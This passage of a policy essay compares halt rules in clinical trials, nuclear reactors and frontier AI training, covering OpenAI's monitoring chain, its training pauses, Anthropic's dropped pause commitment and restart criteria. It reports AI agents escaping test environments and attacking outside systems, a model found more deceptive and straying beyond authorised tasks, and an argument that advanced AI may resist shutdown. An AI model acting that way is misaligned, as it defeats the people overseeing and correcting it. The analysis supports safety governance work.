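In another case, the people in charge followed a prespecified rule and still got an unclear answer. Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that removes deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, in EMERGE and ENGAGE, two trials of the same design that together enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Each person received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks for 18 months, and doctors scored memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale.

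The protocol called for a futility analysis when about half the participants had had time to finish. The analysis used data from 1,748 people up to 26 December 2018. Conditional power, the chance that the trials would succeed, was below the 20 percent limit, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping both trials, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Data kept coming in during those 12 weeks. When Biogen analysed the larger set, the high-dose group in EMERGE had declined 22 percent less than the placebo group, a difference of 0.39 points (P = 0.012). In ENGAGE, the high-dose group had declined 2 percent more than the placebo group.

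The futility calculation projected both trials from their combined trend, on the assumption that they would behave alike. This can make the better trial look futile. For example, a trial that is halfway through with a z of 1.5 has a conditional power of 59 percent if its own trend continues. If the other trial has a z of −0.8 and the statistician projects from the average of the two trends, that falls to 18 percent. Biogen had also raised the high dose partway through for people with a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely, so people who enrolled later tended to receive more of the drug.

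A committee with full discretion might have noticed that the trials were diverging and asked for a few more months. This does not mean that aducanumab worked. Two trials of the same design had opposite results, and in November 2020 none of the 11 advisers who voted at an FDA meeting accepted EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug was effective. The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 because it removed amyloid, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

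The case shows why a false halt is so damaging in a trial. Once participants have stopped treatment and heard that the drug failed, investigators cannot return them to their earlier state. A developer can resume a training run from a saved checkpoint, so one of the main reasons for hesitating to halt a trial does not apply.

### Why engineers remove judgement from a trip

A reactor's protection system has about half a second to act, which is too little time to consult a person. IEEE 603, a design standard that US regulations incorporate, requires a protective action to run to completion once it starts. If the flux reaches the setpoint and drops back a moment later, the rods still fall all the way in. An operator must then take deliberate steps to reset the system.

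Operators can trip the reactor by hand at any time, for any reason, but they can't stop a trip that has begun. Engineers make most of the remaining judgements earlier, when they choose the setpoints and decide when a technician may bypass a channel for testing.

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant was running at low power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither of the two breakers opened. The operators saw that the reactor was still running and tripped it by hand about 25 seconds later.

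The same thing had happened three days before, but the operators had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed that the signal had failed. Investigators discovered this only when they went through the plant's records after the second failure.

The operators at Salem succeeded where the automatic trip failed partly because of their judgement and partly because their switch worked differently. The automatic signal cut the power to a small device in each breaker, which should then have released the latch, but the devices were poorly maintained and stuck. The manual switch also energised a second coil that pushed the breaker open. The NRC later required plants like Salem to connect the automatic signal to that coil too. The operators were a useful backup because their switch did not depend on the part that had failed, and because the reactor's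 low power gave them 25 seconds to spare.

Engineers can also lose the protection of an automatic trip by letting people turn it off. Before a test at Chernobyl in April 1986, operators blocked the trip that would have shut down the reactor when both its turbines stopped. The test was meant to show whether a turbine could power pumps as it slowed down, and the operators wanted to keep the reactor running in case they had to repeat the test. Somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

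A trip that the people running a test can switch off for their own convenience gives little more protection than advice. The operators at Chernobyl switched off such a trip, and they may not have broken the rules by doing so. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1992 that the plant's procedures allowed it when the reactor was running at such low power.

The blocked trip might not have prevented the accident. Chernobyl's control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. As the rods entered from the top of the core, the graphite displaced water near the bottom and briefly sped up the chain reaction. The blocked trip would have inserted the same rods 36 seconds earlier. Automatic action is safe only if the state it leads to is safe, and the operators did not know that inserting the rods could make things worse.

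### What a spurious trip costs

The average US reactor had two or three automatic trips a year in the late 1980s and fewer than one by the 2010s. Most of these trips followed a real fault, such as a failed pump, so they were not strictly spurious, even if the fuel was in no immediate danger. The NRC increases its oversight of a plant that has more than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of operation. It counts manual trips as well, which may give operators a slight reason to hesitate before tripping a reactor themselves.

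A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour loses about $1.1 million a day when shut down, so a trip that takes two days to clear costs more than $2 million. Each trip also stresses metal parts as they cool. Westinghouse designed its plants for about 400 trips from full power over 40 years, and a plant that trips once every two years would use only 20 of them.

An automatic halt is worth its cost if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of the false alarms. If F is the cost of a false halt and H is the harm done by waiting when the alarm is real, it pays to halt whenever the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

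F/(F + H)

Cleaning up after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. With an F of $2 million and an H of $1 billion, the formula gives 0.2 percent. An owner would therefore do well to shut down the reactor on an alarm that was false 99 times out of 100, even before counting any harm to the public.

The same formula can be applied to AI. Suppose a training cluster costs $300,000 an hour to run. A false half-hour pause wastes $150,000, and a false 30-day halt wastes $216 million. If one alarm in 20 is real, the half-hour pause is worthwhile when waiting after a real alarm would do more than about $2.9 million of damage. For the 30-day halt, the damage would have to exceed $4 billion, or the alarm would have to be much more reliable. A developer can therefore make a short pause automatic on weak evidence and require better evidence before extending it.

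### When to act without asking

The medical and nuclear cases suggest four conditions for an automatic halt. The reading must be reliable, there must be too little time to deliberate, a safe state must be known, and a false halt must be tolerable. Reactors largely meet these conditions. Clinical trials fail two of them, because the danger grows slowly enough to allow the days that deliberation usually takes, and because a trial stopped by mistake can rarely be restarted.

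| Condition | Training | Internal use | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable reading | Weak for capability, better for security violations | Better, because the company can log what the model does | Mixed, because harm often happens out of sight |
| Too little time | Only if the model can use tools or reach a network | Often | Sometimes |
| Known safe state | Mostly: save the run and stop | Mostly: cut off access and go back to an older model | Partly, because users may depend on the model |
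| Tolerable false halt | Yes for hours, costly for weeks | Usually | Often not for the whole service |

Capability grows slowly enough during training for people to discuss a halt before ordering one. If capability doubles every four months, a week's delay adds about 4 percent, so speed is a poor reason to automate a capability halt. The better reason is the pressure on the people who would have to order it. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic, and a longer discussion would only prolong it.

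An AI agent that has left its test environment is closer to a reactor surge. It can act many times in the minutes it takes to assemble a meeting, and what it does outside may be impossible to undo. The safe state is also fairly clear, because the developer can cut off the agent's tools and network, save the run and stop it. Stopping that run does not stop copies of the model already running elsewhere, so the halt has to cover every copy the developer controls, though it will not stop a stolen one.

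Employees use new models inside the company to write code and run experiments, and the models often have access to sensitive systems. Stopping such a model by mistake is annoying, but staff can return to the previous one. The main difficulty arises when the halt interrupts an agent halfway through a job, such as moving a database. Developers can reduce this problem by giving agents only tasks that can be reversed or resumed.

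A complete automatic halt is less suitable for public deployment. Hospitals and utilities may have built a model into their daily work, and a false alarm could cut them all off at once. Reactor designers faced a similar choice with containment sprays. A developer can automatically suspend an account or block one type of request. For the whole service, it can use a default halt with a short deadline. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't halt those copies.

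### OpenAI's 30 minutes

OpenAI tried to write a rule for the fast danger in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring covers all tool-using reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use.

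OpenAI describes a chain of detectors. The first inspects the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

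OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the activity likely violates a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

Nobody has to show that the danger is real, and an unclear answer leads to a pause. A default halt should work this way, and the teams don't have to argue about how serious the violation is.

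However, the published rule does not specify what happens if nobody responds. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that call for an immediate pause, but people still have to carry it out. If nobody answers the page, or each team assumes that another is handling it, the activity continues. With a true default halt, a timer would stop the run after 30 minutes unless someone recorded a reason to continue. The research team also helps decide whether the alarm is false, although its own run is at stake.

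Half an hour is a long time for this kind of danger, and the two periods together allow an hour. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be safer. By the earlier calculation, the loss from a half-hour pause is so small that OpenAI could tolerate many false alarms, unless they became frequent enough to make training impractical.

A month later, on 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) called this the first such case that OpenAI had disclosed since its August measures. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone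 stopped it by hand.

If the August deadline applied to this alert, the pause came about two hours late. The detector worked and a person responded quickly, so the failure was in the step between the alarm and the pause. The operators at Salem were watching their reactor, so they noticed within seconds that it was still running, and they had practised what to do. Someone can acknowledge an alert without checking that the run has stopped, so a good procedure would require a second confirmation, perhaps a minute later, that the model is no longer producing output.

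OpenAI has since made part of the rule more like a reactor trip. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI now trains models in offline environments and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a separate mechanism stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Internet contact is a good automatic trigger because there is no legitimate reason for a model to go online from such an environment.

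OpenAI has also considered a default halt for training as a whole. In September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then stop unless someone could justify continuing it. OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make these justifications as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring new complexity. If the standard for the documents were weak, the default halt would again be only advisory.

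### Where the discretion goes

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. For OpenAI's rule, for example, someone had to decide which boundaries are critical and how suspicious activity must be before the system calls a violation likely. After a week of false alarms, an engineer could raise that threshold slightly, and the rule would catch fewer real violations without any change to its wording.

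In the cases from medicine and nuclear power, the decisive judgement came before the event, in a technical detail that few people would have thought to question. The futility rule for aducanumab depended on an assumption about pooling the trials, and a procedure at Chernobyl let operators block the reactor trip.

An automatic rule is not fully objective, because someone must use judgment to set it, but moving that judgment to an earlier time is often the purpose of the rule. An engineer who chooses an alarm level in January does not know which run it will interrupt in June, or whose bonus depends on that run. The choice also leaves a record that others can examine, which a decision made in a hurried call at night may not. The advantage of choosing early disappears if the same people can change the level in June.

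Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to verify whether the conditions for a stop have been met, record the evidence and publish any override. They also argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is only a claim. The September failure supports this second point. Suppose the stopping mechanism develops a hidden fault every two years on average. If the developer tests the mechanism once a year, it will be out of action about a fifth of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 2 percent. The test has to stop a real workload, because a simulated one might not use the part that is broken.

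Another model is the Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. Operators have the same power to trip a reactor, but LaSalle showed how reluctant they can be to use it. An AI developer could easily give its staff a manual stop, but a worried engineer who has to persuade a manager first can only recommend a halt.

### A model that resists the halt

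Unlike a reactor, an advanced AI system might try to keep itself running. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that it might do this because it can't achieve most goals if someone switches it off. If the trigger is a dangerously high level of general capability, the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown by the time the trigger fires.

The hypothetical developer's margin helps to some extent, because the developer halts at 0.22L, several months before the model should reach the limit. But L is a time horizon, and the ability to interfere with a halt also depends on other things, such as which systems the model can reach and whether it has information about how the halt works. A model could have that ability at 0.15L if it helps to maintain the software that would stop it. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence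 against other models, so this is a practical concern. Running the halt on equipment that no model can read or change would protect better than lowering the threshold.

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's main goal. The developer would put the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or closed environments. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could get out and reach a button just outside that shuts it down. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. An AI too weak to reach the button would work on a secondary goal, such as being helpful. One escape route could be a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as the AI visits it, so an AI that gained free access to the internet would use the page to switch itself off.

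Reactor fuel similarly slows the chain reaction by itself as it heats up. Engineers have measured that effect and can calculate how strong it will be. Developers have no comparable way to confirm that training has given a model the intended goal, and Conitzer acknowledges that a model may only appear to have it. The model might also seek shutdown in a harmful way, or delay it while making preparations.

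Conitzer also warns that if a system shuts itself down, its developer may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, repeating this until the safeguard is useless. People may also be tempted to keep a system running because they benefit from it, which is the usual reason for making a halt automatic. The proposal could supplement an outside halt but is too uncertain to replace one. OpenAI's automatic stop on internet access is triggered by much the same event as the web page, but doesn't depend on the model's goals.

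### The action clause

The hypothetical developer faces two dangers, so it needs two kinds of halt. The halt for capability needs no further discussion once the evaluator has used its judgement to decide whether a test is valid. The developer can make this halt fail-safe by copying the steady signal in a reactor's instrument channels. Its training software will run only while it holds an electronic permit from the evaluator. If the evaluator withdraws the permit or does not renew it, the run stops.

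This removes most of the month the developer had allowed for deciding and stopping, which would justify a higher threshold. The developer keeps the threshold at 0.22L for now, because raising it would reduce the margin before the mechanism has been tested.

For likely security violations, the developer cuts off the model's access before anyone judges whether the alarm is real. The evaluator needs someone on duty at all hours to judge the alarms, which is expensive but better than letting the research team clear its own run. The developer adds a third clause: "Training will run only while the evaluator's permit is valid. The permit will lapse one month after each test date unless the evaluator renews it, and the evaluator will withdraw it at once if the score reaches 0.22L. When the permit ends, the system will save the run and stop it within an hour. This stop requires no approval, and nobody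 can cancel it. If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system will immediately cut the model off from all tools and networks. It will stop the run 30 minutes later unless the evaluator records evidence that the alarm is false. Anyone on the training, safety or security teams may stop a run by hand, through separate equipment and without penalty. Each month, we will test all of these stops on a real workload while the evaluator watches."

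## Keeping the halt in force and deciding when to restart

The hypothetical developer's permit would stop a training run within an hour, but its three clauses don't prevent the developer from deleting the whole rule the next morning. They also don't specify when work can restart. A developer that has halted without agreed conditions for restarting will be under pressure to invent some, and the easiest way to do that is to change the rule.

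### What makes each rule binding

A reactor's owner can't quietly raise a setpoint, because the limits are part of the operating licence. To change one, the owner normally has to apply to the NRC, which publishes the application and lets outsiders ask for a hearing. The NRC can fine an owner that breaks the limits or order the plant to shut down. US regulations do let operators depart from a licence condition in an emergency, if they must act at once to protect the public and see no permitted action that would protect it well enough. A senior licensed operator has to approve the departure, and saving money is not a valid reason.

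The stopping boundary in a trial has less legal force, because it only guides a committee. The sponsor has some freedom in interpreting the statistics, but if a US sponsor concludes that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the studies concerned within five working days and notify the FDA, the ethics boards and the investigators. An ethics board can also suspend its approval of a trial linked to unexpected serious harm.

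Most AI halt rules are the developer's own policy, which the developer can rewrite and has the strongest reason to rewrite when the rule starts to restrict its work. In August 2026, as Astra approached the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI wanted it to cover training as well as deployment, but OpenAI alone decides what it says.

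### What AI laws can compel

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it can compel | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Risk assessment, safeguards, access for evaluators and withdrawal from the EU market | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, compliance with it and incident reports | Only if the developer's framework promises a halt |
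| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Not yet, and then only in the same way |

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may not be able to stop a training run.

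SB 53 applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a voluntary halt rule can become enforceable if it is part of the framework. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a training cluster costs to run for three and a half hours at the $300,000 an hour assumed earlier.

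New York came closer to a statutory halt. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

An early dispute over SB 53 showed that compliance can depend on how a developer's safety framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

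In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code of Practice. Its promise to halt is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI notes can go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Separating the documents makes the legal duties clearer, but California's attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary document.

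### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's policy is the main test so far of whether an AI developer can bind itself. The company published the first version in September 2023 and later described it as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

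The commitment had always included an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. The original allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to make a case for regulation to the US government.

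Anthropic argues for version 3.0 partly on the grounds that rivals would keep going if it paused, so less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argues that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic paused until it had such protection, the pause might never end.

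The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. But its test results were too ambiguous to support a strong public case, and US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

The premise about rivals needs to be stronger than it first appears. Suppose three developers each create an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, for a total of about 5.9 percent. If one halts and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4 percent. The halt achieves nothing only if it raises the risk from each of the others by half, to 3 percent. That could happen if the developer that halted had been doing safety research the others relied on, but nobody has measured such an effect.

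The disadvantage of stopping also depends on how long the halt lasts. With capability doubling every four months, a rival gains about 8 percent during a two-week pause but nearly triples its capability in six months. The competition objection is therefore much stronger against an indefinite pause than against a short one.

Events later in 2026 supported some of these premises more than others. When OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer, its rival Anthropic kept going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. TechSpot reported that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

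The premise about persuading others proved less accurate. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents influenced the industry more than any capability score had, and within weeks the leading developers had signed a joint letter on pacing their work. In June, the US government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic was right in February that unclear test results were not persuading anyone, but it did not foresee how persuasive a visible accident would be.

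### The criticism and the partial defence

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning, since it would have cost the company a great deal. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but then justifies a release will not have the same effect.

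They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level.

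Williams and Freund ended up more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an open reversal to a promise the company would not keep, and had already thought a pause unlikely. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Williams and Freund also valued the regular risk reports that version 3.0 introduced, though Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

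This defence is persuasive as a judgement of Anthropic's honesty, but accepting it means admitting that the old rule would have failed when it was needed. It also leaves out a fourth option, which was for Anthropic to promise to halt at a given threshold if a named group of rivals made the same promise. Version 3.0 recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but these do not automatically become commitments when others agree to them.

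### Why trials and reactors avoid the problem

Whoever halts a drug trial or a reactor gets the safety benefit even if competitors carry on. When Pfizer stopped torcetrapib, its patients were safer even though Roche and Merck continued to develop drugs of the same type, because those companies' trials could not harm anyone who had been taking torcetrapib. Similarly, shutting down one nuclear plant does not make a neighbouring one more likely to damage its fuel.

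Competitors also face the same regulator. A rival drug company cannot gain an advantage by ignoring deaths in its own trial, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug.

With frontier AI, people are exposed to every developer's models, so a halt by one developer removes only one source of danger. No regulator makes the others stop at the same point. Developers can bring their position closer to a drug company's by agreeing to halt together or by asking governments to require it.

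### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails a set of tests pauses certain work.
3. The other developers are told, and they pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it has met agreed safety conditions.

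They describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause when one of their models fails the auditor's tests. A law could also require them to pause. The agreement and the shared auditor would reduce the competition problem without new legislation, but developers would need some way to check that the others had really stopped. A shared auditor could check this if it held the permits each company needs to keep training, as the hypothetical evaluator does.

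Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a serious obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. The concern was realistic, since the September calls for slower AI progress have already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Sam Altman also discussed a coordinated pause at a staff meeting that month, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A pause required by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

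OpenAI has since proposed a shared rule, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It would set a series of thresholds based on how far AI exceeds human abilities. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish how its own scores changed over time.

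The proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check. Without those details, companies could all sign and still disagree about whether they had to stop. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two developers can compare scores only if they test on the same text, and perplexity is only weakly linked to any particular danger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to help with monitoring and to change the incentives, which suggests that the company doubts an agreement would hold without government involvement.

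### How reactors and trials restart

US rules require much more before a reactor can restart after a serious event than after a minor one. After an ordinary trip, the plant reviews what happened and its own managers can approve the restart. When Salem's breakers failed in 1983, the NRC responded by requiring every plant to have written criteria for this decision and to name the people responsible and the data they would use. The review compares how the plant behaved with how it should have behaved. If the staff can't identify the cause, the plant must consult a separate group, such as its safety review committee, before restarting.

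The rule is stricter if the reactor exceeds a safety limit. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the owner must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The owner cannot resume operation until the NRC authorises it. LaSalle had not exceeded a fuel limit in 1988, but the NRC's regional office imposed a similar condition by letter.

The FDA can put a US trial on clinical hold under 21 CFR 312.42. The sponsor must not give the drug to new participants and must take current participants off it, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The FDA can impose the hold by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The trial can resume when the sponsor has corrected the stated deficiencies or otherwise satisfied the FDA that it is safe to proceed.

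Once the sponsor sends a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it, so the sponsor knows what it has to fix. If the agency misses this deadline, the hold stays in place and the sponsor still cannot restart.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine pause

In 2020, a vaccine trial stayed paused for six days in one country and nearly seven weeks in another, on the same evidence. AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford were testing their COVID-19 vaccine in several countries when a British participant developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. On 6 September, AstraZeneca paused vaccination in all the trials, which it described as a standard response to a potentially unexplained illness. The trials had already paused briefly in July, when another participant fell ill with what turned out to be multiple sclerosis.

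An independent committee reviewed the case and advised the British regulator, which allowed the UK trials to resume on 12 September. Brazil, South Africa and India followed within days, and Japan in early October. The FDA kept the US trial on hold while it reviewed safety data from all the trials, and allowed it to resume on 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

The reviewers did not establish exactly what had caused the illness. Oxford told participants that either the neurological illnesses in its trials were unlikely to be linked to the vaccine or there was not enough evidence to be certain. The regulators had to decide whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable in a large trial with close monitoring. A rule requiring proof of the cause before a restart might have ended the trials.

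The delay put AstraZeneca at a competitive disadvantage. Moderna finished enrolling 30,000 people in its own US vaccine trial on 22 October, the day before AstraZeneca could restart. But the pause protected AstraZeneca's participants even though Moderna's trial continued. A longer pause could have harmed the public by delaying a vaccine during a pandemic. Halts can do harm in medicine too, which is one reason for regulators to work to a deadline.

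### OpenAI's training pauses

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

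OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered only part of this. It had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold, according to Fortune (2026). That commitment applied to Astra, which OpenAI said on 7 August might have reached the threshold. But the two-week pause began in late July, and no published rule required a pause after a break-in. The framework did name the executives and advisers who would make the decision.

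The framework gave only a general condition for restarting. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra's development would slow until it had "the right safeguards". OpenAI worked out the detailed security requirements during the halt, including stronger isolation for code written by models and a network design in which one compromised system would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order was sensible because that work could help with the rest.

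The repairs failed on 20 September, when a model reached a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. This time it announced the restart conditions along with the halt. It would confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to look for weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment instead.

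OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 23 October, four weeks after announcing the second pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training. Removing internet access is a more convincing remedy than closing one gap, because it also protects against some gaps that nobody has found. But no outside body had to approve the restart.

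In August, OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It is unclear whether the largest run was part of the work that resumed in October.

### The shelved model

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The halt applied to the model's release, and OpenAI still released smaller models from the same generation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

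OpenAI had not published a pass mark for these tests beforehand, so outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

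There were no published restart criteria either, and a new version replaced the old one. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely, just as repeated looks at the data make a false positive more likely in a trial. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests five versions without fixing the problem, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a real improvement, but passing the same tests would be weak evidence of it. The developer should hold some tests back for the final decision.

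The decision still shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons. In November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### The models that the government withdrew

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

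Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why the models were withdrawn for everyone. The models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

The government had not published a capability level or event that would lead to a withdrawal. It also had not announced that the Commerce Department would make such decisions, or what a developer would have to do to get a model back. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". Anthropic could not have prepared for the halt by testing for the trigger or building a safeguard.

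The administration later wrote a framework for these reviews. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An October analysis in Lawfare also concluded that the administration had created a de facto licensing system. A secret framework may give officials a consistent rule, but developers can't plan around it and the public can't tell whether officials follow it.

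| Halt | Trigger published beforehand? | Decider published beforehand? | Restart criteria published beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July and August pauses | Yes for Astra's capability, no for the break-in | Yes | Only in general terms |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public pass mark | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No | No |

Of the three, the government's halt had the most force but came with the least explanation. OpenAI's rules were clearer, but the company could change them. A clinical hold is a better model for AI than any of these because it is legally binding and requires the regulator to give written reasons and reply by a deadline.

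### The restart clause

After a security violation, the hypothetical developer can find the gap, close it and ask the evaluator to attack the repair. It should also turn the failure into a new test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example in which a model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused internal access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access.

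If the cause remains uncertain, as it did with the AstraZeneca vaccine, the AI developer should fix every plausible cause and restart with closer monitoring. The model can start with work that needs no tools, then use tools in a sealed environment, and finally return to internal use.

A halt for capability is harder to end, because nothing has broken. The evaluator can check for a false alarm with one retest on different tasks. Allowing more than one retest would let the developer wait for a lucky result. If the model scores below 0.22L, normal training can resume.

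If the retest confirms the crossing, the developer can still continue in shorter steps. The threshold of 0.22L allows for four months of growth before a halt takes effect. If the developer instead trains for one month, stops, and waits for the next result, it has to allow for only one month of growth, a factor of 1.19. With the same two error factors of 1.5, it can train for another month as long as the latest score is no higher than

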